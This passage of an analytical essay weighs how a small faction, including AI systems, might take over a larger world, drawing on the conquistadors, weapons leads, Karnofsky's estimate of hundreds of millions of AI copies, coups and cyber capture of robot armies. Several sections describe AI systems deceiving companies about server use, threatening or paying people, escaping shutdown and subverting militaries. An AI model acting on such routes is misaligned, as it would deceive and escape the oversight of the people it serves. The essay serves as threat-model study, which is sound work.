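Cortés won with far more than 500 men. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards alone had an R of about 0.01 at most, but their coalition had an R between 0.3 and 2.5, so the two armies may have been fairly evenly matched in numbers. The puzzle is how the Spaniards, about 1 percent of the winning side, came to lead it and then rule their allies.

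Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to a combination of better technology and better diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. He argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that conquest is partly a process of persuading people to obey, and that each victory brings allies for the next battle. One commenter compared this to an epidemic and suggested that once the invader's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest may depend mainly on how many people there are to conquer. Another commenter noted a limit, since large premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million but split within a generation.

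Critics including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that disease was the main reason the Aztec and Inca empires fell. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in late 1520, a few months before the final siege, and the Incas had just been through an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had controlled the Aztec capital for months before smallpox came, that the disease killed his allies too, and that it did not help Albuquerque in Asia. Even if disease had removed 90 percent of the empires' strength, he argued, the invaders would still have faced far larger forces. But an empire that loses most of its people may lose much more than a proportional share of its power, because the survivors may be unable to fight together at all if the chain of command collapses.

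Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at Caltech, also argues that disease does not adequately explain Europe's conquests. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he doubts that smallpox had reached the Incas before Pizarro did. Europeans also conquered territory in Asia, where people had the same immunity as the invaders. Hoffman attributes the conquests mostly to gunpowder technology, which he defines broadly to include armour, fortifications, training and supply. He told Caltech Magazine in *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) that this technology let small numbers of people hold conquered territory. In 1536, for example, 190 Spaniards in Cuzco withstood a year-long siege by more than 100,000 Incas. Pizarro's capture of the emperor Atahualpa is a poorer test of how much weapons mattered, because Atahualpa's 6,000 men were unarmed, according to *Our Long Walk to Economic Freedom* (2022).

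Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, disagrees about the technology, arguing that the military innovations that transformed war within Europe were absent from its expeditions overseas. He argues that the invaders succeeded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to states they couldn't beat. *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* (2008) similarly attributes European success largely to the skilful use of local conflicts. A critic commenting on Kokotajlo's follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, points out that the Portuguese achieved little of note in Japan and even less in China. The Spanish also had much more trouble with the Maya, who were already fragmented, than with the Aztecs. The most vulnerable opponent seems to have been a centralised empire with many discontented subjects, because an invader could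 recruit the subjects and then take over the centre.

These cases are good evidence that a faction with very few resources can end up ruling a much larger population, but they give little reason to think that it could defeat a united one. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could exploit divisions too, perhaps by advising one group of people in a war against another and gradually becoming the real rulers. But the conquistadors knew more about earlier conquests than their opponents did, an advantage that an AI faction might lack. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Today, every government would learn of a first conquest within hours, unless the faction had taken control without anyone noticing.

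### A lead measured in years

Kokotajlo also argues that a faction might conquer its rivals with weapons about 20 years ahead of theirs, measured at the ordinary pace of progress. He expects the largest gains to come from finding the enemy, processing information and coordinating forces, though autonomous weapons would also be important. At 100 times today's pace of progress, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years, and a faction could gain 20 years in about ten weeks. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner likewise writes that "no godlike advances are necessary for a decisive military advantage", although he also expects the leader to produce far more weapons.

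Gaps in technology have sometimes been decisive. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about 50 of its own. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman says the ratio of losses in the opening battles of America's two wars with Iraq was something like 100 to 1 in America's favor. He attributes this to smarter and more accurate weapons, but Biddle attributes much of the 1991 result to Iraqi mistakes.

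Other armies have overcome such gaps. Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896 partly because it had bought modern rifles and artillery abroad. In late 1950 a Chinese army with few tanks, trucks or radios drove much better-equipped American-led forces out of North Korea.

To illustrate a 50-year lead, Kokotajlo suggests imagining the Israeli armed forces of one year fighting the American armed forces of 50 years earlier. The result depends heavily on the years chosen. In 1995 Israel had modern jets and, by most accounts, dozens of nuclear weapons, while the United States of early 1945 had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Without its nuclear weapons, Israel would have struggled against the size of the American forces. American factories built about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, almost certainly more than the number of air-to-air missiles Israel had in 1995.

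If the Israel of 2025 fought the United States of 1975, it would face more than 25,000 nuclear warheads. Fifty years of progress have not produced a reliable defence against the missiles of that period. The American Minuteman III entered service in 1970, and upgraded versions still make up the land-based part of the US nuclear arsenal. A 50-year lead may therefore be decisive if it includes an invention as important as nuclear weapons, or a defence against them, but otherwise it may not be.

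Research that goes 100 times as fast also may not produce new weapons 100 times as fast. Suppose physical tests take up 20 percent of the time in a weapons programme and can't be shortened. If AI does everything else 100 times as fast, the whole programme goes only 4.8 times as fast, and a six-month lead yields 2.4 years of ordinary progress instead of 50. The faction could make 20 years of progress in six months only if such tests took up no more than about 1.5 percent of the original programme's time. It could run many tests at once and replace others with simulations, but it would still need enough real tests to check the simulations.

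The faction then has to manufacture the weapons. If retooling factories takes a year on both sides, each side fields a new design a year after finishing it, so the leader still has the weapon to itself for six months. That is very little time to build a large force and win a world war with it, and rivals would have a year to notice the retooling.

Software avoids much of this delay because a faction can install it on weapons it already has. Kokotajlo thinks better software for piloting drones, aiming missile defences and analysing intelligence might be enough without any new hardware. Such software would help a state with a large arsenal far more than a company with none.

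### Which ratio to count

People who think conquest takes a tenfold advantage and people who think it takes none may be measuring advantage differently. R counts resources, but another measure is what the rivals would have to spend, using their own technology, to match the faction's forces. Suppose the faction and its rivals have equal resources, but each dollar the faction spends on weapons buys as much fighting power as ten of its rivals' dollars. The faction's advantage is then 1 by the first measure and 10 by the second.

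Burdette's team at RAND suggests that a faction's weapons could be at most about nine times as good as its rivals'. With that advantage, the faction could fight everyone else to a draw in open battle with a third of their numbers under the square law, or a ninth under the linear law.

The United States already spends half as much on its military as the rest of the world combined. If its weapons became nine times as good at the same price, it might therefore win an open conventional war against everyone else without an industrial explosion. It would still need enough robots or soldiers to occupy the territory it won, and better tanks and fighters would not prevent nuclear retaliation.

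### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes also estimates how large a population of human-level AI could be. It assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computers that trained it could then do 10^16 seconds of AI work, or about 300 million years, enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each. They would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1 and equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then add to their number by earning money to rent more hardware and by working out how to run more copies on each chip.

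A population of this kind would have no bodies, and people could switch off its servers. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to solve the first problem by connecting AI to robots, vehicles and weapons, because they would benefit from doing so. The AI systems could also persuade, pay or threaten people to get them property and servers, or deceive a company about what its servers were doing. Once they had somewhere safe from shutdown, they could acquire factories and enough weapons to make governments hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky calls this part speculative.

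Limiting the number of copies might not prevent this. If people ran human-level AI on only a small part of the world's hardware, a single escaped system could find plenty of computing power to rent or steal, and it would have few AI competitors.

The essay assumes that AI systems throughout the world, including those that people rely on for protection, work together against humanity. This assumption matters more than the exact number of AI copies. If half of 300 million copies remained loyal, people would have 150 million AI workers, as well as nearly all the world's land, factories and weapons.

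In his 2022 estimate, Karnofsky supposed that human-level AI would arrive in about 2036, but many forecasters now expect it sooner. The largest training runs known in 2025 used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, so an AI that arrived in the next few years would probably take far fewer than 10^30 to train. If it took 10^28, the same calculation would give only about 3 million copies running for a year.

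However, AI companies now have much more computing power than they need to train a single model. Epoch AI's estimates for China imply that the world has the equivalent of very roughly 20 million H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second. These chips could run 200 million copies of an AI if each copy needed 10^14 operations per second, which is Karnofsky's figure. They could run 20 million if each copy needed a whole H100, as Shulman's estimate of the brain's computing power suggests. Google has a quarter of the total, which could run between 5 million and 50 million copies.

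It is also less certain now how much computing power each copy would need. The best models give better answers when they use more computing power on each one, so a model that matched an expert might need far more than Karnofsky assumed. But if software doubled in efficiency every six months, the same chips could run 16 times as many copies after two years. There are also many more machines for AI systems to control than in 2022, including millions of military drones.

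### Taking control of what others own

A faction could gain resources much faster by seizing them than by producing them. A group that took over the American government would gain some control over the country's economy, armed forces and nuclear arsenal. Its R in GDP would rise from almost nothing to 0.35, even if the group built no new robots.

Whether a coup succeeds depends largely on what soldiers expect one another to do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) summarises research showing that units are more likely to obey someone who appears to be in control and to have support. Governments make coups harder by dividing armed force among several organisations. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and that automating their work would weaken this check. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) discusses how a small group could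 use AI to seize power. Plotters who once needed thousands of people to cooperate might need only a few who could give orders to the machines.

A faction might also win over institutions without breaking any laws. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company or country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its favour. Shulman imagines AI systems offering advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind, in return for factories and protection. A government might accept for fear that another would do so first. He adds that AI persuasion would have limits, since people often resist propaganda, but it could make the difference when combined with other methods. Kokotajlo thinks an AI takeover would be mostly non-military.

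Cyber operations could disable a rival's forces or turn them against their owner, and both dangers grow as armies automate. In one of Shulman's scenarios, governments that distrust one another build huge robot armies, unaware that hostile AI already controls the software, and the armies later stop obeying them. The AI faction would go from owning almost no weapons to controlling most of the world's. But this requires security to fail in nearly every major country without anyone noticing. Armies would be much harder to capture all at once if they used separately developed systems and kept some weapons under direct human control.

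A faction can also use threats to make up for a lack of resources. If it could kill most of a country's people, that country's government would have to treat it more like a nuclear power than a criminal gang. Shulman doesn't think such threats alone would let AI systems take over the world, but they could keep others from interfering while the systems built up their strength. The systems might be hard to threaten in return, because they may not care whether particular copies of themselves survive. They would still need to be able to rebuild industry after a war. With today's technology, that would take a very large set of factories, which rivals could find and destroy.

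### Why cohesion matters as much as resources

Alliances, coups and threats change how much of the world fights the faction. Suppose ten countries have equal forces, and one has weapons twice as good as the others'. If the other nine unite against it, its R is 0.11, and under the square law it would need weapons 81 times as good as theirs to fight them to a draw. If it instead fights them one at a time, and after each victory recruits or captures forces equal to half the loser's original forces, it wins all nine wars and finishes with about four times the strength it started with.

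The other countries would have strong reasons to unite after the first defeat or two. Some might join the faction instead, especially if they hated a neighbour or expected others to join. They would be taking a serious risk, because the faction could turn on them later, just as the Spanish broke their treaties with their Mexican allies once they no longer needed their help. A government that knew this might still help the faction if it thought that refusing would make it the next target.

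The faction also needs cohesion. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought one another. Rival groups of AI systems could face the same problem. *cortes ai risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* argues that each group would grow stronger by waiting but might lose its chance if a competitor struck first. Competition could therefore provoke an attack at a much lower R than a single patient faction would choose. It would also make the attack more likely to fail, and people might be able to ally with one AI group against another.

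Nuclear weapons make it less important for opponents to stay united, because a country with missile submarines can retaliate without anyone's help. If an existing nuclear power tried to win over or subvert the other eight, with an independent 90 percent chance of success with each, it would have only a 43 percent chance of succeeding with all of them. A single failure could leave it facing dozens or hundreds of warheads, however many allies it had gained.
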